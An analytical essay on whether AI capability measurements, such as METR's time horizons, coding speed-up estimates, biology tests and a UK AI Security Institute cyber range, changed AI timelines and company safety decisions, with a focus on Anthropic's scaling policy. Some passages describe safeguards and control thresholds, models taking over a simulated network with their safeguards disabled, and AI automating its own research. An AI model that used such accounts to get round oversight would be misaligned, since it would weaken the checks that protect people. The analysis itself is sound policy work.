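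The November update also included work somewhat closer to the open-ended projects that forecasters in METR's 2025 pilot had found more informative. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people on a task that involved scoring philosophical arguments. Someone who expects AI to struggle with judgement can therefore accept every data point on the software trend and still have a long timeline. In Kwa's note, time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, which is another reason to be careful about extending the trend to other work.

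### Why another reading may not settle the date

The formula for the time left assumes that every doubling takes equally long, which may be wrong. An AI system that could do anything a person can would have no longest task, so its time horizon would be infinite. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so many forecasters expect growth to become faster than exponential at some point.

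The AI Futures Project's timelines model had a parameter for this, but there was little data with which to set it. Kwa pointed out in January 2026 that changing it alone could move the model's forecast for the first automated coder, roughly an AI system that could replace a company's software engineers, from 2028 to 2050. One of the model's creators replied that, with their own settings for everything else, a pure exponential gave 2035.

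A simplified version shows why more readings help so slowly. Suppose the first doubling takes *D* months and each later one takes *g* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take

*D* × (1 − *g*^*n*) / (1 − *g*)

months, or *nD* if *g* is 1. Start with an 80% time horizon of one hour in February 2026, and suppose an automated coder needs one working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is 11 doublings. If the first takes four months, the automated coder arrives in October 2029 when *g* is 1, in spring 2028 when *g* is 0.9, and in spring 2032 when *g* is 1.1.

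After nearly 14 months, the 80% time horizon would be about 11 hours if *g* were 1 and 16 hours if it were 0.9. These differ by a factor of about 1.5, while METR's estimates have typically been uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, so a series of readings would help more than a single one. But forecasters might still be unable to distinguish the two cases, even with more than half the time to the earlier date gone.

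### AI 2027 and Greenblatt's longer timeline

*AI 2027*, the best-known timeline published around the same time as METR's trend, was not based on it. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published the scenario, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, in April 2025, a few weeks after METR released its chart. Kokotajlo said that the group had formed its views and mostly finished writing before the chart came out, so the trend wasn't causally relevant, though some readers had assumed it was behind the date. *AI 2027* therefore fails the first test of influence, that the change came after the result.

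Kokotajlo also said that if time horizons were already growing faster than before, this would be clear by the summer and would shorten the forecast. But Kokotajlo's timeline became longer during 2025, as did most others. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), which tracks published medians, found only one forecaster, Benjamin Todd, whose date moved closer that year.

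In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, explained the reasons for a longer timeline in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Greenblatt's estimate of the chance that AI would be able to do all AI research and development by the start of 2029 had fallen from 25% at the beginning of 2025 to about 15%. The estimate for the start of 2033 fell less, from 50% to 45%.

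Greenblatt had thought that training on a much larger scale might bring the 50% time horizon to eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was little more than two. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, faster than every 185 days in 2024, but without a large jump. Greenblatt expected it to double about every 170 days in future. At that rate, models would need between eight and nine doublings, or roughly four more years, to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. Getting there by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, and Greenblatt put the chance of that at about 25%. Even then, automating all research engineering might take about two more years.

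Greenblatt's revision easily passes the first two tests. It also does well on the third, whether the change would have happened anyway, because the argument uses the time horizon at almost every step and would need a different basis without it. But Greenblatt might still have become less confident after using GPT-5, whose release also disappointed people who never looked at METR's chart. A commenter asked whether the revision relied too heavily on GPT-5.

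Later data pointed in the opposite direction. Five months after Greenblatt's post, METR's new tasks put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, shorter than the 96 days that had seemed unlikely. The change of tasks explains some of the difference, but even the old tasks now gave 109 days. So a measurement can have a large, well-documented effect on a careful forecaster's estimate, and the next few measurements can still reverse that effect.

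### Shorter timelines in early 2026

By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was late 2029. The AI Futures Project defines this milestone as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

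They gave four main reasons. They had switched to METR's new tasks and added results for three new models. Partly as a result, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive.

The simple exponential formula gives a rough idea of how much each change mattered, although the group's model is more complicated. An 80% time horizon of one hour is about 12.6 doublings short of three working years, which would take 69 months at 5.5 months per doubling. Shortening the doubling time to 4 months reduces this to 50 months, and then lowering the requirement to one working year reduces it to 44. The faster doubling therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the change, or about two-thirds if the requirement is lowered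 first.

Only part of that change came from new information about AI, namely the results for the new models. Switching to METR's new tasks also steepened the trend for models that already existed. The shorter requirement was a judgement about what counts as an automated coder, which no score on METR's tasks could have established.

Kokotajlo and colleagues still called the time horizon the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding, so the revision passes the second test. The third test is harder because coding agents had become far more useful and popular over the same months, and anyone who worked with them could see it. FutureSearch found that every forecaster it tracked who revised a timeline between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They would have done so if they had all relied on METR's chart, but also if they had responded to the general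 improvement in AI and METR had published nothing.

The group had another check that used much more than METR's data. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's forecasts with what had happened and found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted speed. By July 2026 the figure was closer to 75%. A scenario with many dated predictions lets forecasters combine measurements that have no common scale.

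### Cotra's correction

Ajeya Cotra's reaction to the 12-hour time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a new measurement can change a broad forecast much less than a narrow one. In January, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March, on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra raised that to over 100 hours, if a horizon that long could be measured. Cotra gave less weight to the estimate's wide confidence interval than to the underlying results, in which Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software engineering tasks at least some of the time.

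Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI would be doing all AI research and development by the end of 2026. Others had told Cotra that this seemed a bit high, but after the new result it felt about right again. The result quadrupled the forecast for the test but didn't change the published 10%, although it may have stopped Cotra from lowering that figure.

The correction may have gone too far. If GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about a working week (40 hours), it is close to the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and well below 100 hours. This comparison is rough because the November tasks differ from the old ones.

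Cotra also doubted that very long time horizons would mean much. A manager can divide a year-long project into pieces that several people do in parallel, whereas one person has to debug a failing test from start to finish. If AI agents could do any 80-hour piece and another agent could divide up the work, they might make progress on projects of any size. Full automation could then require a time horizon of a few weeks instead of several years. Cotra didn't think this would fully work, because dividing a project well is difficult. But these required time horizons differ by many doublings, and measuring agents' current time horizon more precisely would do little to resolve the disagreement.

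### A panel forecast nearly reached during the survey

The forecasters discussed so far follow METR closely. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI will be in 2040. Panellists answered on a ten-point scale on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture.

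Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' mean answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% raised it by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

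These changes are modest, given that METR's estimates grew severalfold over the same nine months. The revisions pass only the first test, because the institute doesn't attribute them to any particular measurement in its summary, and many other things happened over those months.

The panel also forecast METR's results. When the survey began, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

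Their longer forecasts were even more cautious. The median expert expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings, so even METR's slow long-run trend would reach eight hours in the second half of 2027. Either the experts expected the trend to slow sharply or they didn't extrapolate it.

Both groups also gave distant dates for AGI, which the institute defined as AI that could affordably outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation. Assuming a majority of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, the median expert expects that agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. A panellist could accept METR's trend and still choose such a date, because software tasks with clear answers are a small part of the work in those occupations.

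The institute could test whether METR influences the panel by comparing answers from before and after the Mythos result on 8 May, although only a few days remained for answers after that date, and people who answer late may differ from those who answer early. A funder could plan such a comparison by asking half of a panel to answer just before a major result and the other half just after it.

### From task length to coding speed-up

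In August 2026 the AI Futures Project stopped relying mainly on time horizons and began giving most weight to coding speed-up, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. Its forecasters use company revenue as a third method. Nobody knows how long a time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite length would be enough. The required speed-up is less uncertain, because it follows more directly from what it means for a company to value AI above all its human engineers.

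The simplest version of the method assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. If *U* is the current speed-up and *U*\* is the speed-up from an automated coder, then

time left = doubling time × log₂[ (*U*\* − 1) / (*U* − 1) ]

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20. They give 21 months, or about May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

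| Change | Months left |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Required speed-up is 32 | 25 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 |
| Current speed-up is 4 | 13 |
| Current speed-up is 1.2 | 33 |
| Current speed-up is 1.04 | 44 |

Raising the required speed-up delays the forecast by only a few months, while varying the current speed-up across its plausible values moves the forecast by more than two and a half years. A good experiment could therefore reduce much of the uncertainty by measuring the current speed-up. Another test score would do little to reduce the uncertainty in forecasts based on time horizons, because it comes mostly from the shape of future growth and the required level.

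Such experiments are hard to run. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that in METR's first trial, AI tools from early 2025 made experienced developers 19% slower, although the developers believed the tools had made them faster. METR's later data gave a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts as another approach.

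Surveys of staff are easier to run but less trustworthy. Anthropic employees' estimates of their own speed-up rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because a model that was ahead of the long-run trend had arrived at the end of the period. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to more cautious colleagues. Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, but a constant exaggeration would affect the level much more than the growth rate. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

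The switch shortened the group's timelines only slightly, and its members became somewhat more confident because the three methods agreed. Kokotajlo found the agreement striking. But the forecasters had chosen the inputs themselves and acknowledged that they might have subconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views. The August revision was almost entirely a change of model, and a funder who looked only at the median date would have missed it.

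### November 2026: a surprising speed-up and new mathematics

Three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic provided something close to the measurement that the new method needed. METR estimated a twofold acceleration in overall AI progress, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The estimate covers overall progress, not coding speed-up, but the AI Futures Project's model predicts both.

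Lifland and colleagues separated the effect of the result from changes to their model. They kept the model and its inputs from August and discarded every simulated future in which AI was not speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, the amount they inferred from METR's report. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in the remaining futures was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the date later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 over those months is slower than in most of the futures that met only the November condition. A simpler extrapolation of recent progress gave July or September 2027.

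The result was so unlikely under the old model that it also counts as evidence against that model. Suppose the group had given 90% weight to a model that gave a speed-up this large a 4% chance, and 10% to an alternative that gave it a 30% chance. After seeing the speed-up, it should give the alternative about 45%. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in their model but reached no firm conclusion. Their final forecast combined the filtered model with several simpler methods.

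Other forecasters reacted within days. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment had moved many people towards shorter timelines. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. Cotra (2026) noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence less than a year away.

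Cotra worked at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain. Mowshowitz thought the findings were consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying, which makes it harder to know how much timelines would have shortened without METR.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his AI timelines in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, and gave AI's rapid advance in mathematics as a major reason. He had earlier thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

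This passes the first two tests, although Patel's post came eight days after METR's assessment, so mathematics may not explain the whole change in the forecast. Nobody had to design a benchmark to find out whether AI could solve problems that mathematicians already cared about. The concerned participants and sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had expected that seeing AI solve novel mathematics problems would teach them little or nothing about the risk of catastrophe. Patel was forecasting something else, but the contrast is another reason not to rely entirely on people's predictions of what would change their minds.

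Benchmark results often surprise forecasters less. In the survey of 2025 forecasts that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. The same forecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Revenue is an imperfect measure of capability because it also depends on prices and on how much computing power companies devote to customers. But these forecasters had a much larger error to learn from on revenue than on FrontierMath.

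Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasts over the previous 18 months had underestimated the pace of progress, including Todd's own projections of existing trends to the end of 2026. FutureSearch points out that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next. If they can, they should revise now. A funder should therefore be careful about treating past large revisions as proof of a measurement's forecasting value, because forecasters could have made some of them before the new results came in.

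## What company documents show about capability results and safeguards

A change in what an AI company does is stronger evidence that a measurement mattered than a change in a forecaster's published date. Forecasters can revise a date easily, but a company that acts on a test result may have to delay a product, pay for safeguards or turn some customers away. Companies also leave dated records, including safety policies they wrote before a test and the system cards (long safety reports) they publish with new models.

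Many of these policies contain if-then commitments. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

### Why a commitment should make a test more valuable

An if-then commitment makes a company more likely to act on a result. In the safeguard example, the test lost half of its value when the company ignored half of the positive results, and keeping such a commitment would restore that half. The commitment also gives staff a reason to build the safeguard early, so that the company can act on a result when it arrives. Anthropic (2026), in a post on the third version of its policy, called this an "internal forcing function" and said it had hoped that staff would treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model.

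The value of a test also depends on what the company must do when the evidence is unclear. In the example, where the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, a company that is free to choose skips the $10 million safeguard if it has no test, and the test with few false alarms is worth $2.65 million to it. If the company has instead promised to add the safeguard unless a test comes back negative, its average cost is $10 million without the test and $2.35 million with it, so the test is worth $7.65 million. However, $5 million of that comes from avoiding a safeguard that wasn't worth its price at these odds, and the company could save the same amount by dropping the promise.

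This kind of promise also gives the company a reason to prefer a test that is easy to pass. If outsiders would suffer most of the harm from a dangerous model, the company gains most from a test that never finds any danger. A funder should therefore check who designs the test and who decides whether a model has passed it.

### The tests on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's original policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. A model needed ASL-3 protection if it could significantly help people with a basic science background to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To prevent misuse, AI classifiers would screen prompts and answers, at first only for help with biological weapons. The company would also tighten security around the model's weights to prevent theft.

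Anthropic first activated these protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. It released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the weaker ASL-2 standard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models gives the results of several biology tests and the company's threshold for each. The table compares the two models with Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier ASL-2 model.

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
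|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning to acquire a bioweapon: improvement over internet only | Up to 2.8-fold is acceptable, 5-fold or more adds significant risk | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| First long virology task | Below 0.5 rules ASL-3 out, above 0.8 rules it in | Under 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Second long virology task | Same | Under 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average score of 22.1% | Passed | Passed | Passed |
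| Bioweapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Staff from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Every participant made critical errors. The average score was 25% for the internet group, 42% for the Sonnet 4 group and 63% for the Opus 4 group.

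The 2.53-fold improvement was within the range Anthropic considered acceptable, but the company judged it too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. That judgment was reasonable because the trial was imprecise. The system card gives the internet group's average as 25% plus or minus 13 percentage points. Varying that average alone across its range gives an improvement of anywhere from 1.7-fold to more than fivefold, which includes both thresholds.

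The trial was also poorly suited to showing danger because Opus 4 could not have reached the fivefold threshold. The internet group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. A funder can catch this problem in advance by asking what the control group is likely to score.

The other tests were also inconclusive. Opus 4 was above the upper threshold on one virology task and between the two thresholds on the other. Sonnet 4 was between them on both. All three models passed the threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test, so the test couldn't distinguish them, and Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the bioweapons questions. Deloitte's specialists, who spent three days questioning the models, thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process. Anthropic concluded that it had not shown Opus 4 to be over the ASL-3 threshold but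 could not rule out that it was.

### Did the tests change the fact, the date or the scope?

Before it had these results, Anthropic had already decided to add ASL-3 safeguards to its next, most advanced model. Its log of policy versions (Anthropic, 2026) shows that it published non-binding plans for the safeguards in October 2024. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025), after launching Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to use the safeguards on the next model even if it had not yet found them necessary. Sonnet 3.7 had improved on weapons-related tasks, and Anthropic expected later models to be near or over the threshold soon. It also wanted practice at running the safeguards, and it paid outside researchers to attack the new classifiers while they were protecting Sonnet 3.7.

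The safeguards were nearly ready by early May 2025. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying at the time, "We're trying to be proactively prepared." On 14 May, about a week before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to adopt. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. A commitment adds less to a test's value if the company can weaken the required response when it expects to have to carry it out.

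The Opus 4 results therefore fail the first test of influence on whether Anthropic would use the safeguards at all, because Anthropic made that decision before it had them. It made the decision after seeing the Sonnet 3.7 results and gave them as a reason. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic would have acted without those results, since it had published its plans months before Sonnet 3.7 and already expected to need the safeguards at some point.

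The launch date depended mainly on when Opus 4 was ready to sell. Test results could have delayed the launch if the safeguards had been unfinished. Having the safeguards ready probably let Anthropic launch sooner, because it did not have to settle whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, which the company noted takes longer as models approach one. Once a safeguard exists and costs little to run, further testing can save a company little more than the running cost, so resolving the remaining uncertainty was not worth much to Anthropic.

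The tests had their best chance of changing which models the protections covered. Anthropic's earlier decision covered only its most advanced model, and a worse result for Sonnet 4 could have extended the protections to it. The company gave Sonnet 4's results as its reason for leaving that model at ASL-2, so the results meet the first two criteria. They fail the third, because Sonnet 4 would probably have stayed at ASL-2 without them. Testing can still be worthwhile when the result confirms the plan, because a different result might have changed the decision.

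Anthropic also kept the right to return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing cleared it, so later studies could inform that decision. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot that found no sign that access to Claude helped. The pilot had only eight participants, all of whom did surprisingly well. The much larger Active Site trial also found no improvement on its main outcome. Anthropic kept the protections despite both null results, and in February 2026 it committed to maintaining them at its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

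Anthropic built the safeguards because it expected a future model to fail a test, so the threshold and the expectation of reaching it seem to have mattered more than any score. A funder who looks only for changes that follow a published result could miss this kind of influence.

### The February 2026 revision

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and explained what it thought had and hadn't worked. It said the policy had led it to develop stronger safeguards, especially more accurate classifiers, and had shown that it could run ASL-3 protections at a reasonable cost. It also noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, that some companies had added their own bioweapons classifiers, and that the same principles had informed early AI laws.

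Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but this mostly didn't happen. The thresholds proved far more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time the trial ended.

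The quick tests could no longer give a reassuring result. When a model passes them, a cautious company can still respond by adding a safeguard it already has, as Anthropic did. It is much harder to persuade a rival or a legislature to make large sacrifices on the grounds that a company could not rule out a risk.

The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It dropped the commitment to pause if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Instead, Anthropic promised a public list of safety goals, which it called a roadmap, and a risk report every three to six months.

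Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, thought that dropping the pause commitment made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a costly and therefore credible sign of danger, and they expected that admitting high risk in a report would have less effect. But they had always doubted that the company would pause. Since its second version, the policy had let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without having equivalent safeguards. They ended up more positive about the revision than they began, because they preferred honesty about the company's constraints to a promise it wouldn't keep.

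Anthropic also argued that its old policy had created a bad incentive not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because the declaration could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This limits how far a funder can raise a test's value by attaching a severe consequence to it. A severe consequence makes the result matter more, but it also makes the company less willing to accept the result.

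The revision is weak evidence that measurements influence policy. Anthropic gave years of ambiguous results as one reason for it, but also cited safeguards that no company could achieve alone and a political climate hostile to regulation. Williams and Freund describe competition as the main justification for the revision, and that would have applied even if the tests had worked perfectly.

Ambiguous capability results had a clearer effect on a smaller decision. The old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. When the company launched Claude Opus 4.5, it found this increasingly difficult to rule out and promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Two weeks later, the new policy removed the threshold. This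 case passes the first two tests and probably the third, since the company had little other reason to make the promise when it did.

### Changed thresholds and missing safeguards

The new policy replaced the old thresholds for automated research with a single threshold, AI that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Under the old policy, if a model could do an entry-level researcher's work, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Under the new policy, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals on its roadmap if a model reaches the research threshold. The same measurement therefore now has less decision value, even if it is just as accurate.

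In May 2026, Anthropic changed another threshold, for novel chemical and biological weapons, with the stated aim of tracking the threat of concern more closely. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company's August risk report acknowledged that its models might give significant help but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but evidence of significant help, which might once have triggered a response, no longer does under this threshold.

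A commitment can also fail after a company has acted on a result. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company had not noticed. The gap led it to retroactively raise its rating of an earlier biological risk. The Next Web's figure of 133 million chats with contractors appears to refer to the same lapse. Another capability test would not have closed the gap, but a simple check that the classifiers were running might have found it much sooner. For a funder, this resembles the case of the dentists who kept removing healthy wisdom teeth, where better practice was worth far more than better evidence.

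### Results at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In July 2025, OpenAI made a decision much like Anthropic's on Opus 4. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* reports that OpenAI treated a new agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry and activated extra safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. A month earlier, it had announced that it expected its next models to reach the "High" level and was preparing for it. As at Anthropic, much of the preparation came before the result, and the company acted because it couldn't confidently rule out the danger.

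Google DeepMind's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reports that the model crossed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks but didn't reach the more serious level that the threshold was meant to anticipate. The company responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards. This case passes the first two tests of influence. It may also pass the third, because an early-warning threshold has little purpose except to trigger preparations, but the model card can't show how fast the work would have gone without the result.

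Some capability results lead to no publicly visible change. In January 2024, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which describes a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI called the trial a starting point for further research and kept GPT-4 on sale. Similarly, Sonnet 3.7 passed Anthropic's threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test but stayed at ASL-2.

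The strongest recent result came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. On 1 December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. The two OpenAI models took over this one without human help in every completed run, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a set-up error had given the models extra access at the start.

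The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models. OpenAI had already given the rating, so the published result fails the first test for whether it influenced the rating. Independent confirmation can still help people who don't trust a company's own tests, and a failure would have given them a reason to question the rating. Scores on the range jumped from no successes to success in every completed run, so the next model's score will probably add little information unless the institute adds defenders or builds a harder network.

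### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

From August to October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had said publicly that the speedup was below the factor of two in its policy. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed some 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

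Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, the score grew at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the data had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the acceleration.

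Mowshowitz points out that a sceptic looking only at public models could still see a single jump and otherwise steady progress. Adding unreleased internal models makes that much harder to believe. Forecasters can therefore learn something from a measurement made inside a company that they could not learn from a better public benchmark.

Even so, METR's figures can't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, which requires AI itself to double the rate of progress. METR's tentative estimate was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress was 1.9 times as fast, AI alone would account for a factor of about

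1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

which is below two. But METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy uses 2018–2024. If progress was already faster in METR's comparison period than in the earlier one, the factor on the policy's scale would be higher than 1.7. Cotra read METR's report alongside the policy and thought that the company had already crossed the threshold.

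Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, five days after METR published. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation in a stock-market filing. Anthropic based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.

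*Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 2 November, before METR published its report, that it might soon reach the threshold. But METR's staff had finished their work at the company on 29 October, and Anthropic had the right to redact the report before publication. Anthropic could therefore have known METR's main conclusions when it made the first filing, so the order of events is less informative than it looks.

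The evidence on the second test is mixed. Anthropic gave its rate of progress, which METR had just estimated, as one reason, but Anthropic also relied on its own expectations. The third test is harder to pass because Anthropic's private estimate in August was already close to two and models were still improving. The company would probably have declared the threshold met before long even without METR's estimate, though the estimate may have brought the declaration forward or made it harder to delay.

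A company that must act only when a current model crosses a capability threshold needs precise measurements near that threshold. If it can declare the threshold met based on expected progress, then trends and estimates of research speed can have decision value before any model crosses it. However, expected progress is even harder for outsiders to check than a score.

The declaration seems to have had little immediate effect, since the revised policy required only work towards existing goals. Anthropic had told investors that it had no plans to let Claude design and build later models without meaningful human oversight, and that it was considering a policy update to preserve human control. If Anthropic makes that update, it would be better evidence of the measurement's influence than the declaration.

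### A delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Smaller-scale research would continue.

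The delay came less than four weeks after METR's assessment, so it passes the first test for that result. It does not clearly pass the second, because Amodei said the aim was better security and alignment and that no incident had prompted the delay. A test result is not an incident, so his statement doesn't rule out a test result as a cause, but it doesn't identify one either.

Something may have changed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. A delay by Anthropic alone was therefore a surprise, at least to a close reader of its documents. METR's findings might explain the delay, but so might worrying behaviour in unreleased models, slow progress on safeguards or pressure before the company's stock-market listing. Amodei had also called for an industry-wide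 slowdown in September, before METR finished its work.

The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Even if METR's assessment caused the entire delay, a funder should value that influence by what the delay achieved, which might be mostly the extra security work.

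### Reasons given after the choice

Companies write their explanations after making their decisions, when they know which results they need to explain. The Opus 4 system card may contain an example. On the second virology task, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both scored between the lower and upper thresholds. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4's performance on the two tasks increased its concern, and that Sonnet 4 remained below the upper threshold. Each description fits the decision about that model. The different descriptions may be reasonable, since Opus 4 did better on both tasks, but a reader can't tell whether the scores led to the decision or Anthropic described them to fit a decision it had already made.

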